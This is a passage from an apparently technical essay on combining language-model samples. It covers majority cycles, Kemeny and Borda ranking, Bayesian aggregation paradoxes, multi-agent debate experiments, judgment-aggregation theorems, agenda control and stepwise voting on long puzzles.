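Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) study a version in which some comparisons are more reliable than others in *Close and Sort*. If p(A,B) now stands for the probability that A belongs above B, the most likely ranking is the one with the highest sum of the log-odds ln(p(A,B)/p(B,A)) over all pairs in which it places A above B. For a short list, a program can check every ranking, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list. They give a fast exact method for cases where two numbers per option are enough to reproduce all the log-odds. This covers Bradley–Terry models and some cyclic preferences.

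They also examined 3,600 sets of verdicts, each from one language-model judge on seven chatbots of similar quality across five questions. About 35% contained a majority cycle. On those sets, the gap between their method's score and the best possible score was 44% smaller than the gap for the Borda ranking. The score measures how well a ranking fits the judge's verdicts, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of the chatbots' true quality, since a judge may be biased.

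More data can show that the error model is wrong. If every vote is right with a fixed probability above one half, enough votes will produce the right majority on every pair, and the cycle will disappear. Suppose instead that the three vote shares stay the same with 1,000 samples per pair. If ABC were the true ranking and q were 0.55, the chance of A getting only 45% of the votes against C would be less than one in a billion. Kemeny's rule would still return ABC, but ABC would be the most likely ranking only under an error model that the votes have ruled out. The rule is therefore best suited to cycles that come from having few samples, while a persistent cycle on a factual question calls for better information.

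### When there is no fact to find

Now suppose the same votes compare three software patches by overall merit, and the samples differ in how they weigh speed against safety. There is then no true ranking for the order ABC to estimate. The votes accurately show that the model tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and any rule that breaks this cycle adds something that wasn't in the preferences. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, the Borda count favors the best average performance, and a random choice gives each patch in the cycle an equal chance. Each rule is defensible, but the designer has to choose among them, and the system shouldn't present the result as a finding about the patches.

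The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish this case from a factual error. Chawla and colleagues found several competing orderings in models' answers about isotope half-lives and city populations as well as in their moral choices. A factual cycle can also be stable. If a model judges which of two cities is larger by their fame, airports and political importance, and picks the city that is ahead on two of the three, it may give the same cyclic verdicts in every sample. Agreement between samples doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because samples can share a factual error or have the same values from training.

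It helps to ask what observation would prove an answer wrong. A census could do this for a claim about populations, but nothing could for a claim about "the better patch" until someone defines "better". A designer can test where the cycle comes from by changing the prompt. If supplying the census figures removes the cycle, the model lacked information. If the samples have all the relevant facts and the cycle disappears only when the prompt says which criterion comes first, the conflict was probably about priorities.

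Some questions about preferences are factual. "Which of these responses would most users prefer?" has a correct answer for every pair of responses, but the users' majority preferences may form a cycle. A judge that reports this cycle is right, and fitting a ranking to its verdicts would introduce an error. The designer should therefore check that the correct answers form an ordering before treating a cycle as a mistake.

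### Samples that differ in both beliefs and values

Many decisions depend on both facts and values, and the samples may disagree about both. Suppose a patch will make a program either faster but less secure or slower but more secure. Two samples decide whether to install it or keep the current code, scoring the outcomes on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| | Chance of "faster, less secure" | Value of "faster, less secure" | Value of "slower, more secure" | Value of current code | Expected value of patch |
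|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 90% | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Sample 2 | 10% | 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Pooled separately | 50% | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Both samples choose the patch, so a vote on actions is unanimous. Averaging their expected values also favors the patch, 9 to 6. But if the system averages the beliefs and values separately and then calculates the expected value, it keeps the current code, 6 to 5.

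The samples agree only because each predicts the effect that it rates 10 and the other rates 0. Whichever effect the patch has, the average rating will be 5, which is worse than keeping the code. Philippe Mongin named this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), he showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities fails when people's beliefs differ.

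The conflict isn't peculiar to averaging. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, consider any procedure that meets these conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values.
- If all members hold the same belief, so does the group.
- The group never chooses an action when every member prefers another.

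They prove that the beliefs must then come from a dictator. In the example, copying sample 1's beliefs would give the patch an expected value of 5 under the pooled values, so the system would also have to use sample 1's values to respect the unanimous choice.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a related result that doesn't assume separate pooling. In his example, an insurer knows only which policies a panel of experts would prefer to sell, and wants to combine their preferences into a single ranking. The insurer and the experts all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities. If the insurer must follow every unanimous strict preference, or be indifferent whenever all the experts are, the result is a form of dictatorship. A stronger condition requires the insurer to prefer one option whenever at least one expert does and none has the opposite preference.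 This leads to a contradiction unless the experts have identical probabilities or identical utilities. These results rely on technical assumptions. For example, the paradox disappears if the value of an outcome may depend freely on the state of the world, but then preferences no longer reveal what anyone believes.

A designer can accept that the system will sometimes overrule a unanimous vote. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) asks which rules let a group both maximise expected utility and update its beliefs correctly on new evidence. Assuming continuity and only a minimal requirement to respect unanimity, he finds that the group must average values linearly and beliefs geometrically, which for beliefs is the logarithmic pool. In the example, the geometric mean of the two beliefs is also 50% after rescaling, so this rule also keeps the current code.

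Mongin's exception for identical utilities suggests a practical alternative to averaging both values and beliefs, in which the user supplies the values and the samples supply only probabilities. Suppose the program's owner cares most about security and scores the outcomes as sample 2 did. Sample 1's belief then gives the patch an expected value of 1, sample 2's gives it 9, and the mean is 5. Averaging the beliefs first also gives 5. With the values fixed, the order of averaging no longer matters, and the average respects any unanimous preference. The samples still disagree about whether the chance of a faster but less secure program is 90% or 10%, but testing the patch could settle that.

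## Debate among model instances

The methods described so far combine samples generated independently. In a debate, each instance of the model reads what the others wrote and can change its answer before the program counts the answers. An instance that overlooked a fact may then correct its answer, but one that was right may also adopt a wrong answer from the others.

### How a debate runs

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard procedure in 2023. As *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it, a debate has four steps:

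1. Several instances answer the question separately.
2. The program shows each instance the question again, along with the others' answers, and asks for a new answer.
3. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. It returns the majority answer from the last round.

In some versions each instance sees only a few of the others, or a central instance merges the answers. Some systems stop only when all the instances agree, though this may not matter much. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) reports a set of tests in which accuracy under majority and unanimity rules never differed by more than a percentage point.

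Debate can also be used for oversight, with models arguing for competing answers to help a judge assess answers it couldn't check alone. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) distinguishes this use from debate that produces answers, and notes that the evidence for debate as oversight is clearest when the debaters can read a source that the judge can't.

### A model in which debate is neutral

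Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that most of the benefit of a debate comes from voting. In their model, each instance keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to that answer's count. After each round, it raises each answer's count by the number of instances, itself included, that gave that answer.

Suppose three instances each start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 2/3. One round can go four ways:

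| Right answers given | Chance | New probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 5/6 |
| 2 | 44% | 4/6 |
| 1 | 22% | 3/6 |
| 0 | 4% | 2/6 |

The average of the new probabilities, weighted by their chances, is still 2/3 because the counts an instance adds contain, on average, the same share of right answers as the counts it already has. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

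In this example, a vote on the instances' first answers would be right 74.1% of the time. Debate lowers this to 72.4% after one round and 71.8% after two. The instances are as accurate on average as before, but they have all shifted in the same direction, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The result requires each instance's belief to equal the average belief of the instances it sees. This holds if all instances start with the same counts and see all the answers. The condition can fail in a ring of four instances where each sees only its own answer and its two neighbours' answers. If all start at 50% and only one answers correctly, the instance opposite it sees three wrong answers and drops to 20%, while the others drop to 40%. The opposite instance's belief will then tend to rise in the next round, although the average over the ring still doesn't drift.

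The most important assumption is that every answer adds exactly one count. A careful proof therefore has the same influence as a bare guess, which leaves out the main reason for holding a debate.

Choi and colleagues tested five instances of two small models on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy when every instance receives all the answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
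| One instance | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting has the best average for both models, but for Qwen its lead comes entirely from two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, voting and two rounds of debate were within 3 points of each other, with debate slightly ahead on average. On simple arithmetic, voting scored 99%, while debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. The last figure is well below the 81% of a single instance, which suggests that debate made the answers worse.

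Another experiment made each instance keep its answer whenever it matched the previous majority. This raised Qwen's two-round average to 76.3%, still just below the plain vote. Freezing every correct answer raised the five-round average to 83%, but this requires already knowing the answers.

### When a correct answer can spread

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from a model in which some responses are more informative than others. Each instance is uncertain which interpretation θ of the question x is right. After reading the responses z₁, z₂ and so on, it updates by Bayes' rule:

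P(θ | x, responses) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · Π P(z_j | θ).

They prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers under these conditions:

- The right interpretation makes a correct answer more likely than any other interpretation does.
- The question itself is most likely under the right interpretation.
- No instance rules out any interpretation in advance.
- Given the interpretation, the responses are independent.
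- At least one first response fits the right interpretation better than any other.

Instances that copy one another violate the independence condition. One correct response may also be too weak to outweigh several wrong ones. Suppose it is four times as likely under the right interpretation as under a wrong one, while four other responses are each twice as likely under the wrong one. Together, the five responses multiply the odds of the right interpretation by 4/2⁴, or 1/4, so an instance that initially gave it a 50% probability lowers that to 20%. Debate helps when the correct responses are convincing enough to outweigh the wrong ones.

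In experiments with seven instances and up to ten rounds, debate beat voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in six. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved on all six benchmarks, including a rise from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests how well models judge instruction-following. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a set of reasoning tasks. The standard errors were mostly 2 to 4 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

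Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories are compatible. Debate is neutral when the instances are interchangeable and every answer has equal influence, but it can help when correct answers have more influence.

### Confidence and diverse starting answers

Stated confidence could provide that extra influence. In the three-instance example, if each right answer added two counts and each wrong answer one, the expected probability of a right answer would rise from 66.7% to 73.6% in one round. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) that beliefs in Choi and colleagues' model drift towards the truth if answers are weighted by confidence and confidence is higher, on average, for correct answers. If models are more confident when they are wrong, beliefs drift away from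 the truth.

Because models are often overconfident, Zhu and colleagues trained them to report calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to use the other instances' confidence when revising. They also tried starting the debate with more varied answers by drawing ten samples and keeping five with as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The table averages accuracy over eight test sets, two of which are parts of a third.

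| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Diverse starting answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Both | 75.1% | 70.6% |

Some of the improvement probably comes from the training itself, which also rewarded correct answers. When the starting answers were diverse and the training left out confidence, the averages were 73.1% and 69.3%, so confidence added about one to two points.

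Selecting samples for diversity can also lower the share of right answers. If eight of ten samples are right and the other two give different wrong answers, selecting five for diversity keeps both wrong answers and only three right ones, so the share falls from 80% to 60%. Selecting for diversity helps only if the instances can identify the right answer among those selected.

Yoa and colleagues use a model's confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. A leading instance first answers alone, then consults others one at a time only if the probabilities of its answer tokens indicate low confidence. On 500 competition mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven samples and 74.8% for an ordinary debate. It beat voting by only four problems, but it used 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for voting and 11,800 for debate.

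Debate did badly when small models judged whether a solution was correct. Laddha and colleagues had three instances criticise each other's verdicts for up to five rounds, then took a majority vote if they still disagreed. Every debate they tested was less accurate than its strongest member alone. The best scored 87.04%, against 87.81% for the same model without debate, and the best team of different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes/no verdict gives the instances little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread. This can't be the whole explanation, because judges on LLMBar also choose between two options, and debate helped Gemini there.

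### Unanimous answers that form a cycle

Debates usually produce agreement, whether or not the answer is right. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss 4,158 exam questions. After the last round, the three models agreed on 97% of them. Of the 1,963 questions on which they had initially disagreed, 469 (23.9%) ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. Debate still did better than a vote without debate in their comparisons, but these errors show that agreement is a poor signal for when to act without review.

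Wang and colleagues average the models' stated probabilities and pass a question to a person if more than one answer remains plausible. This method flagged 81.9% of the cases where the models all agreed on a wrong answer, but also 31.9% of those where they all agreed on the correct one. Simple confidence thresholds did nearly as well.

Debate can lead instances to agree on each question while their answers to different questions remain inconsistent. Suppose three instances start with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the program holds a separate debate on each pair. If the outvoted instance gives in each time, all three choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The majority preferences were already cyclic before the debates, but now each instance endorses the whole cycle, and the 2–1 votes that might have revealed the conflict have become unanimous. Debating complete rankings avoids this if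 the instances converge on a single ranking.

### Whether discussion makes cycles rarer

Political theorists have argued that discussion can prevent cycles without producing agreement on the best option. People who talk a question through may come to focus on the same issue, such as how much risk to take, and then rank the options along one scale. This brings their rankings closer to being single-peaked.

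In the earlier software example, the options were to hold the update back (H), run a trial (T) or release it to everyone (E). The rankings HTE, TEH and EHT formed a cycle because the third put the trial last. If discussion changed that ranking to ETH, the three instances would still have different favourites, but the trial would beat each alternative 2–1.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean tested this idea in 2013 with data from deliberative polls. In these polls, a sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues in small groups with balanced briefing material, and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants' rankings were closer to single-peaked after the discussions. The change was larger for issues that had received less public attention and for people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

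Simple conformity can also reduce cycles. *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (Columbu, De Martino and Giansanti, 2007) simulates voters who start with random rankings. Each voter considers everyone whose ranking differs from their own on at most a fraction R of the pairs of options, and adopts that group's majority ranking if it is transitive. With 1,001 voters and five options, the chance of a transitive overall majority rose from 54% without interaction to about 90% at R = 0.8. With four options, it did not improve.

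The benefit also disappeared at R = 1, where every voter sees all the others. If the overall majority is transitive, everyone adopts it, and if it is cyclic, nobody changes position, so the chance of a cycle stays the same. A standard language-model debate also shows every instance all the answers, so this kind of conformity wouldn't make cycles less likely there. However, the simulation contains no arguments, so it can't test whether discussion leads voters to a shared scale.

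The language-model debate studies discussed here don't measure cycles or single-peakedness before and after discussion, so they don't show whether debate has this effect on models. Qian's results give some reason to doubt it. In debates on 50 political and social questions, models kept their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Instructions about tone mostly changed how much agreement they expressed, with strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But each model chose only one option per question, so the study couldn't detect changes lower in the models' rankings, like those that removed the cycle in the software example. A direct test would collect complete rankings before and after a debate and compare them with rankings from instances that answered twice without discussion.

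## Votes on linked questions and successive steps

A majority cycle is one example of how majority answers to linked questions can contradict each other even when each sample's answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a model planning a move to a new server must decide whether to move the customer records (a), move the order records (b) and delete the old database (c). It should delete the old database if and only if it moves both sets of records.

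| | Move customers (a) | Move orders (b) | Delete old database (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | no |
| Sample 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority moves all the records and then keeps an empty database running. No sample proposed this plan, and the rule forbids it.

Drawing more samples doesn't help if they keep splitting this way. If the model produces only these three plans, a vote over many samples breaks the rule whenever each plan has less than half the samples. Majority preferences over the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB form a cycle under the same condition, because "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" are also linked judgments.

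A court can find by majority that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it, yet find by majority that the defendant isn't liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the modern discussion to Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, and earlier versions to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922.

### List and Pettit's theorem

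Other voting rules run into the same trouble. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider rules that meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of samples, provided that each sample's answers are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which sample gave which answers.
- Systematicity: whether the system accepts a statement depends only on which samples accept it, and in the same way for every statement.

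They prove that no such rule always returns answers that are complete, consistent and closed under logic (the system accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The theorem applies whenever the questions include two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

The server example proves the result for three samples. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the system accepts a statement depends only on how many samples support it, and "a", "b" and "not c" have two supporters each. If two are enough, the system accepts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, it can't accept "not c", so completeness forces it to accept c. But c implies a, which the system can't accept because a also has only two supporters.

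### Medians and averages of linked numbers

Numerical estimates can conflict in the same way. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts forecast a country's productivity, employment and GDP. By definition, GDP is productivity times employment, and each expert's forecasts satisfy this equation.

| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × workers |
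|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

Neither the medians nor the means fit together. For the means, the size of the gap follows from a standard identity:

mean(xy) = mean(x) · mean(y) + cov(x, y).

The covariance is −74 here because the experts who expect more workers also expect less output from each. The mean total output would equal the mean number of workers times the mean output per worker only if the covariance were zero.

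Averaging preserves sums, so averaged probabilities are the same whether the program merges options before or after averaging. But averaging can break independence, which requires the chance of two events both happening to equal the product of their separate chances. Suppose one sample gives two unrelated servers a 90% chance each of failing, and another gives them 10% each. The chance of both failing is 81% in the first sample and 1% in the second, which averages to 41%. The average chance for each server is 50%, and multiplying those gives 25%. The averaged probabilities are still valid, but they imply that the servers tend to fail together.

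Geometric means preserve products but not sums. For the experts' forecasts, they give a productivity of 102.3, 29.4 million workers and a GDP of 3,004, which are consistent up to rounding. However, they would break a link such as "total spending is public plus private spending". A designer can therefore choose a suitable average when all the links are sums or all are products, but many plans contain both.

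Dietrich and List prove that the problem is general. Their theorem keeps universal domain, anonymity and the requirement of consistent results, but replaces systematicity with three milder conditions. First, the result for each question must depend only on the answers to that question. Second, if the group splits between two sets of answers, swapping the two sides' answers must swap the result. Third, if a member switches to the collective answers, those answers must not change. No rule meets all six conditions when three or more judgments can be inconsistent together even though any smaller selection of them is consistent, as with productivity, employment and GDP.

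The median fails only the consistency requirement. The mean also fails the last condition. If half the group estimates 10 and half 20, the mean is 15, but it rises when someone switches from 10 to 15. This gives members a reason to exaggerate, since someone who finds the mean too low can raise it by reporting more than they believe. Exaggerating in this way can't pull the median towards their own estimate. Exaggeration matters mainly for committees that include a model someone else controls, because samples from one model have no stake in the result.

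Dietrich and List conclude that the median performs reasonably well overall. If members judge independently, and each has a better than even chance of not guessing too high and a better than even chance of not guessing too low, the median converges on the truth as the group grows. The inconsistency then disappears, because the true values are consistent with each other. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. Under weaker ones, the median still improves with group size but may never become fully reliable. The stronger result is of little use for repeated samples. If a model produced the three forecasts in the table equally often, a thousand samples would almost always have the same inconsistent medians as the three experts.

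### Repairing the plan

The usual remedy is to vote only on some questions, called premises, and derive the answers to the rest. If the server system votes on a and b, it moves both sets of records and must then delete the old database. But it could also vote on a different pair instead.

| Settled by vote | Forced by the rule | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| a yes, b yes | c yes | Sample 1's |
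| a yes, c no | b no | Sample 2's |
| b yes, c no | a no | Sample 3's |

The choice of premises thus determines which option wins, much as the bracket does in a knockout tournament. The sequential majority procedure that Nagai and Ono (2026) apply in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* extends this idea to longer lists of questions. It takes the questions in order and checks for consistency at each step, so its results can depend on the order.

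When the premises are facts, voting on them can be much more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose a software release is safe only if three separate checks hold, all three do hold, and each sample judges each check correctly 70% of the time, independently. Only 34% of samples will get all three right and conclude that the release is safe, so a large vote on the conclusion will reject the release, while large votes on the separate checks will get all three right.

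Voting on premises can also approve a choice that every voter opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees who own their firm consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three agree that the danger is serious, two that the device works and two that the loss of pay is bearable. A vote on premises would therefore approve the purchase, but all three employees oppose it because each doubts a different premise. Approving it might be right if the doubts are errors of fact. However, whether the loss is bearable is partly a value judgment, and the majority has no special claim to be correct about that.

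Voting on whole plans guarantees consistency because the winner is always a plan that some sample proposed. In the server example, though, the vote is a three-way tie. Longer plans rarely match exactly. If samples make the most common choice on each of 20 independent parts 90% of the time, only about 12% of them will make it on every part.

Another option is to consider every plan that obeys the rule and choose the one closest to the samples, counting one point for each answer that differs. Each of the three proposed plans is 4 points from the samples in total, and doing nothing is 5, so this also ends in a tie. With unequal shares of samples, the most common of the three plans would win. Kemeny's rule does the same for rankings. This method uses partial agreement between long plans, but someone has to decide whether a disagreement about deleting a database should count the same as one about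 moving a file.

A system can also leave questions open. If it accepts an answer to one of k linked yes/no questions only when more than (k − 1)/k of the samples support it, the accepted answers will be consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the samples differ from each accepted answer, so at least one sample must match them all. Because that sample is consistent, the accepted answers are too. With three questions, support must exceed two-thirds, and no answer in the server example has that much. With ten, it must exceed 90%.

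None of this is necessary if the samples can be arranged from left to right so that, on every question, all the yes answers are on one side and all the no answers on the other. With an odd number of samples, the middle one then agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that sample's. List and Pettit call this arrangement unidimensional alignment. Single-peakedness similarly keeps majority rankings consistent.

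### How the order of votes decides the outcome

Linked decisions are often made at different times. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers other spending in September, the earlier votes restrict what it can consistently decide. An agent that calls a model afresh at each step is in the same position, except that it may not have access to its earlier decisions.

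The order of votes matters even more when each vote replaces one option with another. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) analyse a majority cycle among four options in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*. With the options relabelled, the rankings are ADCB, CBAD and BADC. Suppose a system starts with A, considers one proposal at a time and keeps the winner of each vote.

| Order of proposals | First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Final choice |
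|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | B beats A, 2–1 | C beats B, 2–1 | D beats C, 2–1 | D |
| D, C, B | A beats D, 3–0 | A beats C, 2–1 | B beats A, 2–1 | B |

If B, C and D are proposed in that order, three successive majority votes move the choice from A to D, even though all three samples rank A above D.

Suppose the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as plans that differ in cost and speed, and each voter prefers points closer to a personal favourite. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chain of majority votes then links any point to any other, unless some point is unbeaten, which is very unlikely (as stated in Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989, *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*). *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this result to much more general preferences and notes that the chain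 can end at a point that everyone likes less than another available one.

Whoever orders the proposals could therefore lead the voters almost anywhere. Suppose a purchasing agent holds contract A and asks three fresh samples to compare its current contract with each new offer. A supplier who knows how the samples tend to split can offer B, then C, then D, and each swap will pass 2–1. The supplier can then offer to restore A for a fee small enough that all three samples would accept, and start again. The agent can be exploited as a money pump even though no sample has cyclic preferences.

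In practice, the supplier's power has limits. Feld and colleagues point out that the agenda setter must know the voters' preferences, and that voters must be willing to switch for tiny improvements. They also show that votes pull outcomes towards the centre. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and the smaller it is, the more steps it takes to lead the voters away from it. If all the median lines pass through one point, no proposal can beat that point. A model whose samples scatter evenly around one plan should therefore be hard to steer away from it, while one whose samples favour a few very different plans is easier to steer.

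An easy defence is to put the original option to a final vote. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally requires this. The final vote limits the agenda setter to outcomes that beat the status quo. In the four-option example, only B beats A, so the supplier could no longer reach D.

An agenda setter can sometimes get her favourite option even when voters anticipate later votes. Ali and colleagues study this case, with a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result. Suppose she likes D best, then C, B and A, and has three rounds. The voters can work out that accepting B in the first round will eventually lead to D, while rejecting it will lead to C. A majority prefers D to C, so B passes. More generally, with enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite exactly when every other option has an alternative that both she and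 a majority prefer. This result requires a known last round. Ali and colleagues cite work showing that an unlimited chance to reconsider severely restricts the setter.

Collecting all the pairwise votes before choosing removes the agenda, but the system then needs a rule for cycles. *BlitzRank* (2026), a method for ranking documents with a language model, treats all the items in a cycle as tied. Here that would tie all four options, including D. The Ranked Pairs rule, which *p-orderings* (2025) reviews, breaks a cycle by discarding its narrowest win. It would keep the unanimous vote for A over D, so it could not choose D here. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) pairs answers at random, which keeps outsiders from setting the order, but chance then determines how the order affects the result.

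### A million steps without an error

Voting at every step can work very well when each step has a right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves.

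Their system makes separate calls for each move. Every prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the resulting position. The program keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p and all the wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

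1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose one sample in a thousand is wrong.

| Required lead k | Chance of error per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and required a lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong and tended to be wrong on the same moves. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

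This success depended on the prompt supplying the strategy, so that the model never had to plan, and on the right move always being the most likely answer. If a wrong answer has a 60% chance and the right one 40%, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) report results for o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that involves swapping two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few. With 13 pieces per side, the solution takes only 195 moves, but voting at each step never completed it.

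Their remedy, also called LEAD, makes the model's answers consistent across neighbouring steps. If all samples for a move agree, the program accepts that move. Otherwise, it has the model write out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. It resamples any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then votes on what the sequences imply for the current move. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 runs.

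| Pieces per side | One sample per move | Vote on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Looking ahead helps because a wrong move may lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later. It isn't always better than plain voting. With 14 pieces per side, a Qwen model solved the puzzle in every run with plain voting but in only 84% of runs with LEAD. The method also assumes that earlier moves were right, so if one was wrong, the program will discard sequences that conflict with it.

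### Steps without a right answer

In both puzzles, the correct moves all lie on one path to a fixed goal, so they can't conflict. Many agents' steps have no such guarantee. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and a step in devising a plan may have uncertainty that no amount of sampling removes.

Suppose a coding agent repeatedly compares three versions of a program, two at a time, and each sample has a 60% chance of picking B over A, C over B, or A over C. If the agent samples until one version leads by ten votes, it will make each of these choices 98% of the time, so it is more likely to keep cycling through the versions than it would be with single samples. To stop the cycle, it needs a record of the versions it has rejected or a fixed ranking of its criteria.

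Hägele and colleagues point out that random variation usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it, much as the effects of option order compound over several steps. If an action can't be undone, no later vote can reverse a mistake. An agent can still vote before acting, since sampling proposals changes nothing in the world, but that vote has to rely on the predictions in the samples about what the action will do.

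The order of decisions matters here too. If the server system votes first on moving the two sets of records, its rule then requires it to delete the old database, although two of the three samples would have kept it. If it votes on the deletion first, it keeps the database, moves only one set of records, and can still move the other set later.
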